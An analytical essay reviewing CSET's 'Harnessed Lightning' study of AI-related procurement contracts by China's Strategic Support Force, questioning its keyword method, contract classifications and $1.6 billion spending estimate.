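# AI purchases by China's Strategic Support Force: the contract evidence in CSET's "Harnessed Lightning"

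## What the Strategic Support Force was and what CSET studied

The Strategic Support Force (SSF) was the branch of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, for space, cyber, electronic and psychological warfare. It existed from the end of 2015 to April 2024. Much of the public evidence on its purchases of artificial intelligence (AI) comes from 2020 contract notices. Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021) collected and sorted these notices in *Harnessed Lightning*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They found 343 contracts for AI-related equipment awarded by PLA units and state-owned defense companies. The SSF awarded 65 of them, more than any other service branch.

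### A force assembled from existing units

China created the SSF on December 31, 2015, according to C4ISRNET's *China dissolves Strategic Support Force focused on cyber and space* (2024). It was part of a wider reform under Xi Jinping, who chairs the Central Military Commission, the PLA's high command. The reform was meant to get the services to fight jointly under regional theater commands, break up headquarters prone to corruption, and draw more on civilian resources, according to Wuthnow's *A New Step in China's Military Reform* (2025). Until then, the PLA's information warfare units had been spread across the organization. Costello and McReynolds (2018), in *China's Strategic Support Force*, describe the new force as centralizing most of the PLA's space, cyber, electronic and psychological warfare capabilities. PLA doctrine treats coordination among these disciplines as essential in future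 wars, which probably explains why satellite operators and cyber units came under one headquarters.

A Space Systems Department and a Network Systems Department did the operational work, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Strategic Support Force update overview*. The space department launched and operated satellites. Analysts at the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research body, thought it was probably also responsible for using spacecraft in orbit against other satellites. The network department had a broader remit than US Cyber Command, its closest American counterpart, because it combined cyber operations with electronic and psychological warfare. Between 2017 and 2019, Wuthnow writes, the SSF also took over the PLA's Information Communication Base, which ran the fiber-optic cables and other networks that the services share. The force therefore had a good deal of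 ordinary infrastructure to maintain, and some of its "AI-related" orders are for that infrastructure.

PLA units appear in procurement notices under five-digit cover numbers, and Fedasiuk and colleagues matched some of these to a probable owner. The SSF buyers in their study include the space launch centers at Xichang and Wenchang, a tracking and communications office, a communications brigade, the Northwest Academy of Nuclear Research, a survey and mapping institute in Xi'an, an academy for equipment command and the Information Engineering University. These are technical and scientific establishments, so an SSF contract is not necessarily for cyberattack or space combat. For example, the mapping institute bought ocean and climate modeling software, and the nuclear research academy bought a drone-borne instrument for measuring how fragments scatter, which would be useful on a weapons test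 range.

Not every test base belonged to the SSF. The Huayin Conventional Munitions Test and Training Base has a cover number similar to those of the launch centers, but Fedasiuk and colleagues attribute its order for a jamming drone to the Ground Force.

Base 311, or Unit 61716, was the SSF's psychological warfare unit. Fedasiuk and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that it manipulated social media ahead of Taiwan's 2018 local elections. They mention this when discussing an SSF contract for software to monitor and cluster public opinion online. But the buyer was the Information Engineering University, and the fact that both belonged to the SSF is weak evidence that Base 311 would use the software.

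### Dissolution and successors

China dissolved the SSF on April 19, 2024. *A Disturbance in the Force* (Dahm, 2024) explains that its two departments became the Aerospace Force and the Cyberspace Force and moved directly under the Central Military Commission. On the same day, Xi inaugurated a third body, the Information Support Force, and put Lieutenant General Bi Yi, a former SSF deputy commander, in command. According to Mulvaney's *The PLA's New Information Support Force*, the PLA now has four services (army, navy, air force and Rocket Force) and four "arms" (the SSF's three successors and a logistics force).

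Offensive cyber operations and electronic warfare went to the Cyberspace Force. The Information Support Force probably runs and defends military networks, allocates the electromagnetic spectrum, and provides weather, navigation and mapping services. Wuthnow takes this list from an assessment by two outside analysts, Costello and McReynolds. If the list is right, the Information Support Force is now responsible for the kind of work behind the SSF's weather and mapping purchases, while the launch centers would fit most naturally in the Aerospace Force.

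The PLA never explained why it abolished the SSF, and analysts disagree about the reason. According to China Brief's *Planned Obsolescence* (2024), the force was probably a transitional structure that held space, cyber and information units until they could stand alone. Wuthnow doubts this because the PLA had never before set up a major headquarters as a temporary arrangement, and its logistics force, founded in 2016, had not needed a transitional structure. He is also unconvinced that corruption was the cause, because the Rocket Force had a worse record and survived. He thinks the SSF had become an extra layer of management that did little to coordinate the units beneath it and made it harder for Xi to see what they were doing. Despite this disagreement, the SSF's 2020 purchases are a reasonable guide to what its successors inherited. Wuthnow says the space and cyber units kept the same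 people, missions and locations throughout, and according to *Planned Obsolescence* the successors likely kept those units and missions.

Evidence on how the three forces stand in 2026 is thin. An April article, RNA Media's *China’s ISF and Cyberspace Force Boost Information Warfare Capabilities*, treats them as still existing, but it comes from a minor outlet. Acting or unconfirmed officers appear to hold many of the PLA's top posts during an anti-corruption drive, according to *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026), from the Singaporean broadcaster CNA. In November, observers were using insignia and seating at a meeting in Beijing to work out who the new theater commanders were, according to The Star's *China’s new PLA theatre chiefs identified as anti-corruption drive clears ranks* (2026). How far the purge has reached the SSF's successors is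 unclear.

### Two policies behind the purchases

Chinese planners divide the PLA's modernization into three phases. Mechanization, a priority from the 1980s, meant modern vehicles and platforms. Informatization, the main effort since the 1990s, means networks, sensors and data. Intelligentization, a term that first appeared in China's 2015 defense white paper, means equipping the force with AI and autonomous systems. The phases overlap a good deal, and some units were still replacing towed artillery with self-propelled guns while others were flying drones. This overlap is one reason a notice with "intelligent" in its title can describe anything from machine learning to fairly ordinary automation.

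Military-civil fusion is China's policy of drawing civilian companies and universities into military development and moving military technology into the civilian economy. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) traces it to a 1978 strategy under which Deng Xiaoping had defense companies make civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced the present policy in 2007, and Xi made it a pillar of his defense program. In procurement, the policy aims to give the PLA access to civilian technology and to make the large state-owned defense companies compete for contracts. Chinese officials have used the phrase less often in public in recent years, though the goals appear unchanged.

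### From requirement to award

Because military-civil fusion also seeks bids from companies that have never worked with the military, and they can only bid for projects they know about, the PLA publishes notices of many of its needs. CSET's work is based on these notices.

A purchase can produce several documents. A unit may first publish a requirement, which describes something it lacks. It may then send out an inquiry, typically a request for price quotations, or solicit bids. After choosing a supplier, it publishes an award notice. Several companies usually compete, but sometimes the buyer goes straight to a single vendor, which is called sole-source procurement. The unit may later publish a notice changing or cancelling the project. Not every purchase goes through all of these steps.

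Fedasiuk and colleagues gathered 66,207 notices from 2020. The table gives their counts for the main types and the share with a secrecy grade.

| Type of notice | What it shows | Notices | Confidential or secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | A need | 5,620 | 52% |
| Inquiry | A possible purchase | 12,931 | 5% |
| Bid solicitation | A project open to competing bids | 10,691 | 30% |
| Award after bidding | A winning supplier | 17,239 | 13% |
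| Sole-source award | A supplier chosen without competition | 3,847 | 8% |

The three grades are public (公开), confidential (秘密) and secret (机密). Confidential and secret are the lower two of the three levels in China's state secrets law. The highest, top secret, does not appear in CSET's collection. About a quarter of the 66,207 notices were confidential or secret. CSET had the title of every notice, but only the public ones came with further fields, which can include the requesting unit, the end user, the budget and the winner.

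As the table shows, more than half of the requirements are restricted but only about one award in eight, so the PLA seems more guarded about its needs than its purchases. That is somewhat encouraging for a study of awards, but the restricted awards may well be the important ones. Fedasiuk and colleagues also think it likely that the PLA's largest AI programs are classified or otherwise missing from their data.

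Requests can also reveal more about the technology than award notices do. *China’s Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) uses "request for proposal" (RFP) as a general name for documents that invite offers, and some of these are very specific. One RFP for software to detect deepfakes asked for four detection models and three benchmark datasets. Award notices tend to be terse. McFaul and colleagues list one for an "Auxiliary Decision-Support System", whose Chinese title begins with a character meaning "a certain", and the notice gives little other detail about the product.

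A request for proposals (RFP) shows only what the buyer wants. Probasco and colleagues point out that the requests do not show whether any proposal led to a workable system that the PLA adopted. A contract award is stronger evidence because it names the winning supplier and often the price, but it does not show that the supplier delivered the product, that the product worked or that anyone used it.

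### The question CSET asked

Fedasiuk was a research analyst at CSET, Melot a software engineer and Murphy the head of translation. They complained that most analyses of military AI dealt with what states hoped to do with it. This was especially true of China, whose officers write at length about future warfare while the PLA reveals little about its actual capabilities. The three therefore asked what the PLA was already buying, and in particular which commercial off-the-shelf products it could obtain. They used contracts as evidence because, they argued, a military with limited money would not spend it on things it considered useless.

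That argument is sensible, though it makes a stronger case for interest than for capability. Where the contract notices were too vague, Fedasiuk and colleagues also used articles by PLA officers, research papers and company advertisements. For command and control, where they had only 15 contracts, they describe several products because the vendors claimed the Chinese military as a client or partner. They acknowledge that procurement records could not confirm each purchase. A reader who wants to know what the PLA bought, rather than what its theorists and suppliers promised, has to separate the contracts from the other sources.

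CSET has since studied the subject twice more, using newer and larger collections. McFaul and colleagues used 2,857 award notices to study who supplies the PLA with AI. Probasco and colleagues read more than 9,000 RFPs to see what the PLA wants, above all for command, intelligence and targeting. Both collections run from January 2023 to December 2024, and China dissolved the SSF about two-thirds of the way through that period.

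Neither study breaks its results down by service branch. McFaul and colleagues sort theirs by type of supplier. Probasco and colleagues sort theirs by military task and deliberately avoid counting, since many requests involve several tasks or techniques. So there is no newer figure to compare with the SSF's 65 contracts, and neither study can show whether the SSF's former units bought more AI or less once they had new headquarters.

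## From 66,207 notices to 343 AI contracts and a spending estimate

The figure of 65 SSF contracts depends on how Fedasiuk and colleagues decided what to count. In four steps, they narrowed down the 66,207 notices published between March 30 and December 1, 2020.

| Step | Notices left |
|---|---|
| All procurement notices | 66,207 |
| Awards of equipment contracts, including software | 21,086 |
| Public awards | 18,354 |
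| Awards with at least one of 14 keywords in the title | 523 |
| Awards kept after manual review | 343 |

The 343 contracts are 1.9 percent of the 18,354 public awards in the analysis. However, the study's breakdown by type of notice adds up to 18,573 public awards, 219 more, and the study has three different totals for public notices of all kinds (45,868, 49,493 and 49,913). These discrepancies hardly affect the result, since the higher count of awards would lower the AI share only to 1.8 percent.

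CSET's *Raw Data Used in the Production of Harnessed Lightning* explains that state-owned defense companies count as extensions of the PLA in Chinese procurement records. An order by a state-owned rocket maker is therefore a PLA contract. The five service branches awarded only 3,726 of the public contracts, while state-owned companies, theater commands and institutes under the Central Military Commission awarded the other 14,628. AI accounts for 5.0 percent of the service branches' contracts but only about 1.1 percent of the rest. The SSF awarded the most AI contracts of any branch mainly because it published the most contracts, 1,674. Its AI share, 3.9 percent, was the lowest of the five.

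### What counted as AI

Fedasiuk and colleagues began with explicit phrases such as "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning". They then added broader words, including "intelligent", "automatic", "unmanned", "algorithm", "prediction" and "robot", to miss fewer contracts. The broader words also matched a lot of irrelevant material. The Chinese word for "learning", for example, matched military education as well as machine learning. Manual review removed 180 of the 523 contracts, about a third.

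AI has no settled definition. The US Defense Department's, which "Harnessed Lightning" cites, covers machines doing tasks that normally require human intelligence, including decades-old autopilots as well as deep learning. Chinese defense engineers often mix up the terms for unmanned and autonomous systems, and the notices contain few technical details. "Harnessed Lightning" therefore uses a broad definition that includes most equipment described as "intelligent". Fedasiuk and colleagues counted off-the-shelf drones, automatic weather monitoring and intelligent power distribution. They excluded molds for making drones, wing parts, intelligent welding systems and automatic drilling equipment because they saw no clear connection to AI.

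"Harnessed Lightning" counts automatic weather monitoring as AI but excludes automatic drilling, and it is hard to find a principle that justifies the distinction. Some of the research contracts it counts are also doubtful. One package includes work on algorithms that use the principles of seismic imaging to estimate how deep a projectile penetrates. The paper classifies this package under autonomous vehicles, as a munition, although such calculations need not involve machine learning.

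Vehicles are the largest source of doubt. They make up 121 of the 343 contracts, and "Harnessed Lightning" acknowledges that remotely piloted aircraft are difficult to tell from autonomous ones in the notices. The AI share would be 1.2 percent if all vehicles were excluded, and between 1.2 and 1.9 percent if only the remotely piloted ones were.

### Checking the labels with Elicit

CSET's researchers checked their own judgment with Elicit, a research assistant that the research lab Ought had built on OpenAI's language model GPT-3. In one test, they looked for contracts that the keywords had missed. They gave Elicit the 523 labeled contracts as examples, but not the keywords, and had it go through 1,000 rows of the original dataset. Elicit flagged a few more contracts, but the researchers read them and found that none was really about AI.

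Finding no misses in 1,000 awards is mildly reassuring, but if AI contracts are about 2 percent of awards, only about 20 of those 1,000 would be AI contracts. Even if the rows were a random sample of the public awards and Elicit overlooked nothing, the result would still be compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with about 55 missed contracts among the 18,354.

The other test concerned what each contract was for. Fedasiuk and colleagues had sorted the contracts by hand into seven military applications, such as intelligence or logistics, and a category for everything else. Elicit learned from some of these labels, then labeled the contracts itself and matched the human labels 50 percent of the time. One of the three researchers then reviewed the mismatches, changed some of the labels and ran Elicit again, which raised the agreement to 62 percent. Where the labels still differed, the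 researchers kept the human one.

Part of that improvement was built into the procedure. Elicit used the human labels as its examples, so changing them altered both what it learned from and the answers it had to match. The starting point of 50 percent was also not high, since a tool that labeled every contract a vehicle would have matched about 35 percent of the final labels. The weak agreement may reflect the limits of GPT-3, or contract titles too vague for anyone to sort reliably. Having a second person label the contracts independently would have helped separate these explanations, but *Harnessed Lightning* reports no such comparison. The ChinAI newsletter's writer, excerpted in CSET's *IBM Watson Leaves China in Defeat* (2021), found the initial mismatch funny but gave credit for the attempt to double-check the results.

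The mismatch makes any breakdown of the SSF's purchases by application less certain, especially because each category holds only a few contracts. It does not affect the total of 343 contracts or the SSF's 65, because those counts depend only on whether a contract counted as AI.

### A keyword with two meanings

One of the 14 keywords, 自主 (*zizhu*), has a second meaning that the manual review seems to have missed at least once. The word means "autonomous" in robotics, but in Chinese industrial policy it means independent of foreign suppliers, as in the slogan 自主创新 (*zizhu chuangxin*), translated as "independent" or "indigenous" innovation. DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, connects Xi Jinping's use of this slogan to national security. After a wave of US technology sanctions in 2018, he gave a series of speeches on the need to rely less on foreign technology.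 The related phrase 自主可控 (*zizhu kekong*), literally "autonomous and controllable", refers to technology under domestic control.

Fedasiuk and colleagues list several AI-related contracts for electronic warfare. One, from the SSF's Xichang launch center, is for the "autonomous and controllable transformation" of a software configuration management system, which programmers use to keep track of versions of their code. Such a system has no obvious need for autonomy or use in electronic warfare, but a military would want to replace a foreign one with a Chinese product. The launch center was most likely paying to reduce its dependence on foreign software. This is an inference, because "Harnessed Lightning" prints only an English translation of the contract's title, but the wording exactly matches the stock phrase for replacing foreign technology. If the inference is right, the contract does not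 belong among the SSF's 65.

One wrong contract in 65 changes little, but there may be others. A reader of Chinese could look for them in the Chinese titles of all 343 contracts, which CSET has released.

### How 343 contracts became $1.6 billion

Fedasiuk and colleagues estimate that the PLA spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. They reach this figure with two multiplications. In 2017, the last year for which China published the detail, equipment took about 41 percent of the defense budget. They apply that share to the official budget for 2021:

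0.41 × $209 billion ≈ $86 billion for equipment

They then assume that AI's share of equipment spending equals its share of public contract awards:

0.019 × $86 billion ≈ $1.6 billion for AI

Of the 343 notices, 205 state a value. The cheapest contract, for a sound-and-light alarm, cost $1,300, and the most expensive, for a platform to manage drone data, cost $3 million. The 205 contracts total $49 million, an average of about $240,000 each. (An endnote gives the total as 3.5 billion yuan, or about $500 million. The $49 million figure is right, and the yuan figure should be about 0.35 billion.) If the other 138 contracts cost the same on average, all 343 would total about $82 million over eight months, or $123 million a year, which is about one-thirteenth of the spending estimate.

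The gap comes from the second multiplication. The 1.9 percent is a share of the number of contracts, and it would equal AI's share of the money only if AI contracts cost as much, on average, as everything else the PLA buys. But the equipment budget also pays for warships, fighter aircraft and missiles, and a warship costs far more than a software package. Eight months of an $86 billion budget, spread evenly over the 18,354 public awards, would be about $3.1 million per contract, which is slightly more than the most expensive AI contract with a stated price and 13 times the average one.

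The estimate also depends on which buyers are included. Most of the 18,354 awards came from outside the service branches, many from state-owned companies buying parts and supplies for their own work, while the $86 billion is the military's own equipment budget. Applying the service branches' AI share of 5.0 percent to that budget would give $4.3 billion instead of $1.6 billion, so the method does not measure spending very well.

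### Whether the estimate is a floor

Fedasiuk and colleagues present the $1.6 billion estimate as a minimum because the most expensive AI projects are probably secret, and because AI is still an emerging technology, so more of the money goes into research than into finished products.

Both points are plausible, and they are good reasons to think that the PLA spends more than $123 million a year on AI. But they do not make $1.6 billion a minimum, because that estimate already applies the 1.9 percent to the whole equipment budget, including any secret part. It would be a minimum only if AI took at least 1.9 percent of that budget, which public contracts cannot establish. The true total could be well above $1.6 billion if there are a few large classified AI programs, or below it if most of the budget goes to ships, aircraft and missiles with little AI in them.

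Fedasiuk and colleagues take their upper limit from earlier CSET research, which estimated that China spent no more than about $2.7 billion on defense-related AI research in 2018, "and possibly much less". They conclude that military AI spending is in the low billions of dollars. But an upper limit on research spending in 2018 does not apply to purchases in a different year, so the two figures do not really form a range.

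### The comparison with the United States

CSET's online summary describes the PLA's investment in AI as "roughly equivalent" to that of the US military. The comparison is between $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion for China and two US figures for 2020: $800 million to $1.3 billion for AI, and another $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion for unmanned and autonomous systems. Since the Chinese contracts include drones, the comparable US figure is the sum of the two, $2.5 billion to $4.8 billion. The Chinese and US ranges overlap only between $2.5 billion and $2.7 billion, so even by CSET's own numbers, the United States probably spent more.

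Adjusting for purchasing power could narrow the gap, because a dollar's worth of yuan buys more in China than a dollar buys in the United States. Fedasiuk and colleagues write that the yuan has more than four times the purchasing power of the dollar, but they seem to have misread the statistic, which is the number of yuan needed to buy what one dollar buys in the United States. That number is about four, and a dollar exchanges for about seven yuan, so a dollar's worth of yuan buys less than twice as much in China. The adjustment would raise $1.6 billion to about $2.8 billion, which is within the American range. Fedasiuk and colleagues also caution that general price comparisons do not capture the costs of many military goods, and they call any comparison of the two countries' spending "inherently complicated". A bigger problem is that the $1.6 billion figure is too uncertain for the notices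 to show whether the two militaries spend similar amounts.

### The 2025 method

McFaul and colleagues used several hundred Chinese keywords to find award notices that might concern AI. They then sorted these by title, using one list of words that indicate AI and another of words that indicate something else. Separately, they used OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini to assess each notice against a written definition. They accepted the result when the two methods agreed, and a person read the notice and decided when they didn't. They also used the model to extract prices, bidders and winners, and checked a sample of its work by hand.

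"Harnessed Lightning" also defines AI contracts broadly. It includes anything that may involve AI-enabled systems, hardware that may contain or support such systems, and the collection, processing or labeling of data, but excludes medical systems.

This method reserves human review for the difficult cases, which is sensible with thousands of notices, but nobody routinely reviews a notice that the keywords and the model both get wrong. The keywords are also broad: the AI list includes "software", "data" and "server", along with 自主 on its own, with no exception for the phrase about domestic control. The non-AI list includes 改造 ("renovation") and 电 ("electricity"), a character that also begins the Chinese words for "electronic" and "electromagnetic". A title can therefore match both lists, and McFaul and colleagues do not explain which one takes precedence. They describe the model's annotations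 as accurate but give no error rate.

Of the 2,857 notices, 2,090 include a value, totaling $535.5 million. The average is about $256,000, close to the 2020 average, so the published AI contracts were still small. If the remaining notices had the same average value, the total would be about $730 million over two years, or $365 million a year. That is less than a quarter of the $1.6 billion estimate for 2020, even though the collection of notices is much larger.

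A set of contracts from January to April 2023 is missing, so McFaul and colleagues compare only May to December of each year, a period they describe as seven months although it is eight. The number of notices rose 20 percent, from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024. They report a 16 percent increase, possibly because they divided by the 2024 figure instead of the 2023 one, which gives 16.8 percent. The total value rose 12.5 percent, from $162.8 million to $183.2 million.

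### Why the two datasets do not make a trend

It is tempting to put the two collections side by side.

| | 2020 contracts | 2023–2024 contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Period | April to November 2020 | January 2023 to December 2024, with a gap in early 2023 |
| AI-related awards | 343 | 2,857 |
| Awards with a stated value | 205 | 2,090 |
| Total stated value | $49 million | $535.5 million |
| Average stated value | $240,000 | $256,000 |
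| Final decision on what is AI | People, for every keyword match | People, only where keywords and model disagreed |

The later study counted 1,249 awards in eight months of 2024, more than three times the 343 in eight months of 2020. It used far more keywords and included data processing, which would have raised the count even if the PLA's purchases had stayed the same. Some of the increase may still be real, given the PLA's interest in AI and the growth between 2023 and 2024. The buyers differ too. State-owned companies and other bodies outside the service branches awarded 155 of the 343 contracts in 2020, while in the later collection the PLA itself was usually the buyer and state-owned companies appeared less often.

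Comparing shares would avoid some of these problems. The share for 2020 is 1.9 percent. A matching share for 2023 and 2024 can't be calculated without the total number of Chinese military procurement documents from that period, and McFaul and colleagues say only that their notices are a small fraction of it. The best test would be to apply one method to both collections.

### Access to the documents

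Outsiders cannot run that test with what CSET has published. CSET says the raw award data behind the 2021 study are on GitHub, but the release contains only the 343 selected notices. Each has up to ten fields, such as the title, buyer, supplier and price, and CSET added machine translations of some of the text. Readers can use these to check whether a contract concerns AI, add up the prices and correct the labels. The release omits the 180 contracts that failed the manual review and the thousands that matched no keyword, so readers cannot check what the selection missed or calculate AI's share of the spending. CSET also removed text that would reveal where the notices came from, which makes the omitted notices harder to find. The PLA had blanked out parts of some notices before CSET collected them.

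The RFPs behind the 2026 report are even harder to check. Probasco and colleagues identified them with the 2025 keywords and model, and had the model translate them into English. They went back to the Chinese originals of the documents they analyzed, and quote some at length. But because the RFPs are no longer online and the material is sensitive, the report doesn't cite individual documents. Readers who want to trace a quotation have to contact the researchers.

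## What the Strategic Support Force bought

The SSF awarded 65 AI-related contracts, more than any other buyer except the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC), a state-owned maker of rockets and satellites whose institutes and subsidiaries awarded 82. Fedasiuk and colleagues call the SSF the "most active" branch in procuring AI. It did award the most AI-related contracts of any branch, but they made up a larger share of all contracts in at least one other branch.

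| Branch, by AI share | AI share | AI-related contracts | All equipment contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground Force | 8.5% | 58 | 682 |
| Rocket Force | 5.8% | 4 | 69 |
| Air Force | 5.0% | 10 | 199 |
| Navy | 4.6% | 51 | 1,102 |
| SSF | 3.9% | 65 | 1,674 |

The SSF awarded 45 percent of the branches' equipment contracts but only 35 percent of their AI contracts. AI made up a smaller share of its equipment contracts than of any other branch's, but only the Ground Force's share was clearly higher. At the Ground Force's rate, the SSF would have awarded about 142 AI contracts instead of 65. The smaller gaps mean little, because about a dozen more AI contracts would have put the SSF level with the Navy, and the Rocket Force's share depends on just four contracts.

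### Uses across the whole dataset

The next table shows how Fedasiuk and colleagues sorted all 343 contracts. The figure for "other" is the total minus the seven named categories.

| Application | Contracts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent and autonomous vehicles | 121 | 35% |
| Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) | 63 | 18% |
| Predictive maintenance and logistics | 38 | 11% |
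| Information and electronic warfare | 29 | 8% |
| Simulation and training | 22 | 6% |
| Command and control | 15 | 4% |
| Automated target recognition | 14 | 4% |
| Other | 41 | 12% |

Most of the SSF's contracts were for ISR, information warfare and autonomous vehicles, according to Fedasiuk and colleagues, who also think it was more interested in information and electronic warfare than the other branches were. They show the SSF's breakdown in a bar chart without stating the numbers. The categories also overlap. For example, they put multilingual text processing under ISR in their main discussion but under information warfare in their appendix on the branches.

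"Harnessed Lightning" concludes that "a plurality" of the PLA's equipment contracts relate to information operations and dominance of the electromagnetic spectrum, but its own count does not support this. Information and electronic warfare accounts for 29 contracts, fewer than vehicles, ISR or maintenance. Adding every ISR contract would bring the total to only 92, below the 121 for vehicles. The report may be using "plurality" loosely, since it also says that a plurality of the Ground Force's contracts concerned vehicles, maintenance and electronic warfare, which are three separate categories.

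CSET also writes in its online summary that the PLA is "stepping up investment" in information operations and in radar systems to jam and blind US sensors. The contracts cover only eight months, with no earlier period for comparison, so they cannot show an increase.

### What a notice reveals

According to CSET's notes on the released data, 331 of the 343 notices name the supplier, but only 232 name the end user. In the other 111, a phrase such as "Strategic Support Force" may be the only clue to who the end user was.

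Fedasiuk and colleagues describe roughly 20 of the SSF's 65 contracts and give prices for two. They often used suppliers' websites to work out what the products do. This is a reasonable way to interpret a short title, but a company's catalog does not show which product the SSF ordered, or whether the company made something different for it. A company may also claim the SSF as a customer when no contract confirms it. DataExa, which sells software for war games and combat decisions, lists the SSF among its clients, but Fedasiuk and colleagues could not confirm from procurement records that the SSF bought the command software they describe.

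### Weather, maps and foreign languages

One of the SSF's most expensive contracts, worth $1.1 million, went to Nanjing Britronics Machinery for an "automatic high-altitude image detection system". The product is a weather instrument, although its English name suggests a camera for aerial or satellite photography. The Chinese name of the matching product on the company's website, which Fedasiuk and colleagues give in an endnote, contains 气象 (*qixiang*, "meteorological"). CSET warns that machine translation handles product names badly, which may explain the error in the English name.

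"Harnessed Lightning" correctly says that the system measures weather, but gives its range as 36 to 200 kilometers above the ground, and 200 kilometers is well into space. The figures are more likely a maximum height of 36 kilometers and a horizontal range of 200 kilometers, which would suit equipment for tracking weather balloons. The paper does not name the unit that bought the system, but the SSF ran launch centers, where crews need to know the high-altitude winds before a rocket flies.

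Unit 61540, the mapping institute in Xi'an, ordered high-precision positioning algorithms, systems for correcting forecasts, and ocean and climate models. Such models can help a navy as well as a weather service, because temperature and salinity affect how sound travels underwater, and therefore how well sonar works. The titles that Fedasiuk and colleagues quote do not mention sonar or submarines.

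The SSF's largest known ISR purchase was equipment for measuring the weather. The ISR label is fair under the definition used by Probasco and colleagues, which covers efforts to understand the whole operating environment, including neutral and civilian activity. They discuss weather and ocean forecasts under that heading. However, a reader who sees that the SSF spent heavily on ISR will probably think of spying on foreign forces.

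In August 2020 the SSF ordered a "geospatial information perception and intelligent analysis subsystem" from Beijing Uxsino Software. Fedasiuk and colleagues give this as an example of systems "to be embedded in satellites", but they also compare Uxsino's products to those of Oracle, the American database company. A database company seems more likely to have supplied software for storing and searching map data on the ground. They mention other orders for satellite systems, including ones for analyzing images and combining data from several sensors, but attribute them jointly to CASC institutes and SSF units, so it is unclear which the SSF bought.

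The purchase closest to traditional intelligence work was a "multilingual intelligent text processing system", which an unnamed SSF unit ordered from Nanjing Glaucus-Tech in November 2020. Fedasiuk and colleagues think it was meant to analyze foreign-language documents, which fits the title. They also quote the company's claim that one of its products translates foreign languages into Chinese with 80 percent accuracy, at 20 words every 150 milliseconds. But that product is for speech recognition, so the figures may not apply to the text system the SSF ordered.

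### A fragment counter read as damage assessment

In July 2020, Unit 63672 bought a drone-borne "fragment distribution measurement system" from a company in Xi'an. Fedasiuk and colleagues call this application "particularly useful in battle damage assessment", which means working out what a strike has hit and how badly it was damaged. They identify Unit 63672 as the Northwest Academy of Nuclear Research but do not discuss why a nuclear research institute would need to assess battle damage.

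Their only supporting source is a paper on civilian mining, *A real-time analysis of rock fragmentation using UAV technology* (Bamford, Esmaeili and Schoellig, 2016). The researchers flew a small camera drone over a pile of rock fragments in a laboratory, and software calculated the distribution of fragment sizes almost in real time. Mining companies need this information to improve their blasting, and collecting it by hand is slow.

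The paper shows that a drone can measure the results of a planned explosion. Weapons laboratories also take such measurements when they test a warhead or study how a structure breaks up, so the SSF contract reads more naturally as a purchase of a test instrument. Damage assessment would require measuring the condition of the target. Probasco and colleagues found later PLA requests that do fit damage assessment, including one for an "airborne damage assessment platform" and others for algorithms that measure structural damage in panoramic drone images.

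### Public opinion and network security

The SSF's Information Engineering University ordered an "internet public opinion AI clustering system" in November 2020. Clustering software groups posts or articles by similarity, so a user can see which subjects people are discussing. "Harnessed Lightning" links the purchase to manipulating public opinion, including abroad.

The supplier, Zhengzhou Meicheng Electronic Technology, was an electronics wholesaler. Fedasiuk and colleagues describe three products on its website, priced from $6,000 to $56,000, that record the websites and searches of people on a network and link them to real names. An institution would use these products to watch its own users. They do not cluster public opinion, so they are weak evidence of what the university received.

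Chinese universities also have a domestic reason to buy opinion-monitoring software. "Harnessed Lightning" cites a web page from KnowleSys, a large supplier of this software, as evidence that a naval academy was a customer, and the page's title is about how colleges should deal with public opinion on campus. The SSF's university may have wanted its system for this purpose, or for teaching, research or influence operations, all of which fit the contract's title.

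No notice in the dataset mentions Base 311, the SSF's psychological warfare unit, so the contracts contain no direct evidence of the unit buying AI. Fedasiuk and colleagues think this is probably because of the unit's secrecy, and they may be right.

The same university bought an "intelligent network traffic analysis system" and, according to the appendix, a platform for early warning of cyber threats. The platform contract is probably the one that the main text describes as an SSF award to EverSec, also in November 2020. EverSec supports China's national computer emergency response team, and an early-warning platform is defensive. The company also advertises data mining, internet blocking and censorship services. Fedasiuk and colleagues write that SSF units evidently buy some of EverSec's services, but the only EverSec purchase they describe is the warning platform.

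### Ordinary equipment labeled as electronic warfare

Electronic warfare means using the electromagnetic spectrum to detect, jam or deceive an enemy's radios and radars, and protecting one's own. Fedasiuk and colleagues list seven AI-related contracts in this field, five of them placed by SSF units. The last column of the table below describes each contract in plainer terms, inferred from its title and buyer.

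| SSF buyer | Item | Likely use |
|---|---|---|
| Communications brigade | Automatic protection switches for optical fiber lines, and optical amplifiers | Moving traffic to a spare line when a cable fails |
| Tracking and communications office | Power amplifier and smart pressurizer | Transmitting to spacecraft and keeping moisture out of antenna equipment |
| Northwest Academy of Nuclear Research | Automatic frequency modulation device for enclosed spaces | Unclear, perhaps laboratory testing |
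| Wenchang launch center | Intelligent terminal for collecting environmental noise | Measuring noise around the site |
| Xichang launch center | "Autonomous and controllable" change to software management | Replacing foreign software |

None of the five is obviously a weapon or a jammer. The fiber equipment is the hardest to explain as electronic warfare, because its signals travel as light inside a cable. A protection switch can also work without AI, by changing to another line when the light becomes too weak.

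Fedasiuk and colleagues write that several SSF units bought AI-based fiber switches, amplifiers and frequency systems "used in cognitive electronic warfare", jamming that learns and adapts to the enemy's signals. The two sources they cite explain the concept but not the Chinese equipment. One is a definition from the British arms company BAE Systems, and the other is an article about the US Air Force's F-15 jets.

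The two remaining contracts on their list are much more convincing. The Ground Force awarded one for research on a drone that detects and jams microwave signals, and the Air Force awarded the other for algorithms that detect radar targets. Papers on adaptive jamming and related subjects from three units that Fedasiuk and colleagues assign to the SSF are some evidence of its interest in electronic warfare, but not of any purchase. Two of those units, 91404 and 93175, also have numbers that look more like Navy and Air Force numbers.

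### Drones, simulators and underwater vehicles

The SSF bought several drones and "intelligentized" simulation systems from Lyncon Tech for use in or near Lhasa, the capital of Tibet. Fedasiuk and colleagues cite public reports that the force was experimenting with drones to carry supplies from Lhasa to troops near the disputed border with India. The location makes this a plausible use for the drones it bought. They also mention swarms "with potential combat applications", apparently because Lyncon is a leading supplier of swarm technology. But they don't say that the SSF bought a swarm, and Lyncon could have sold it single drones.

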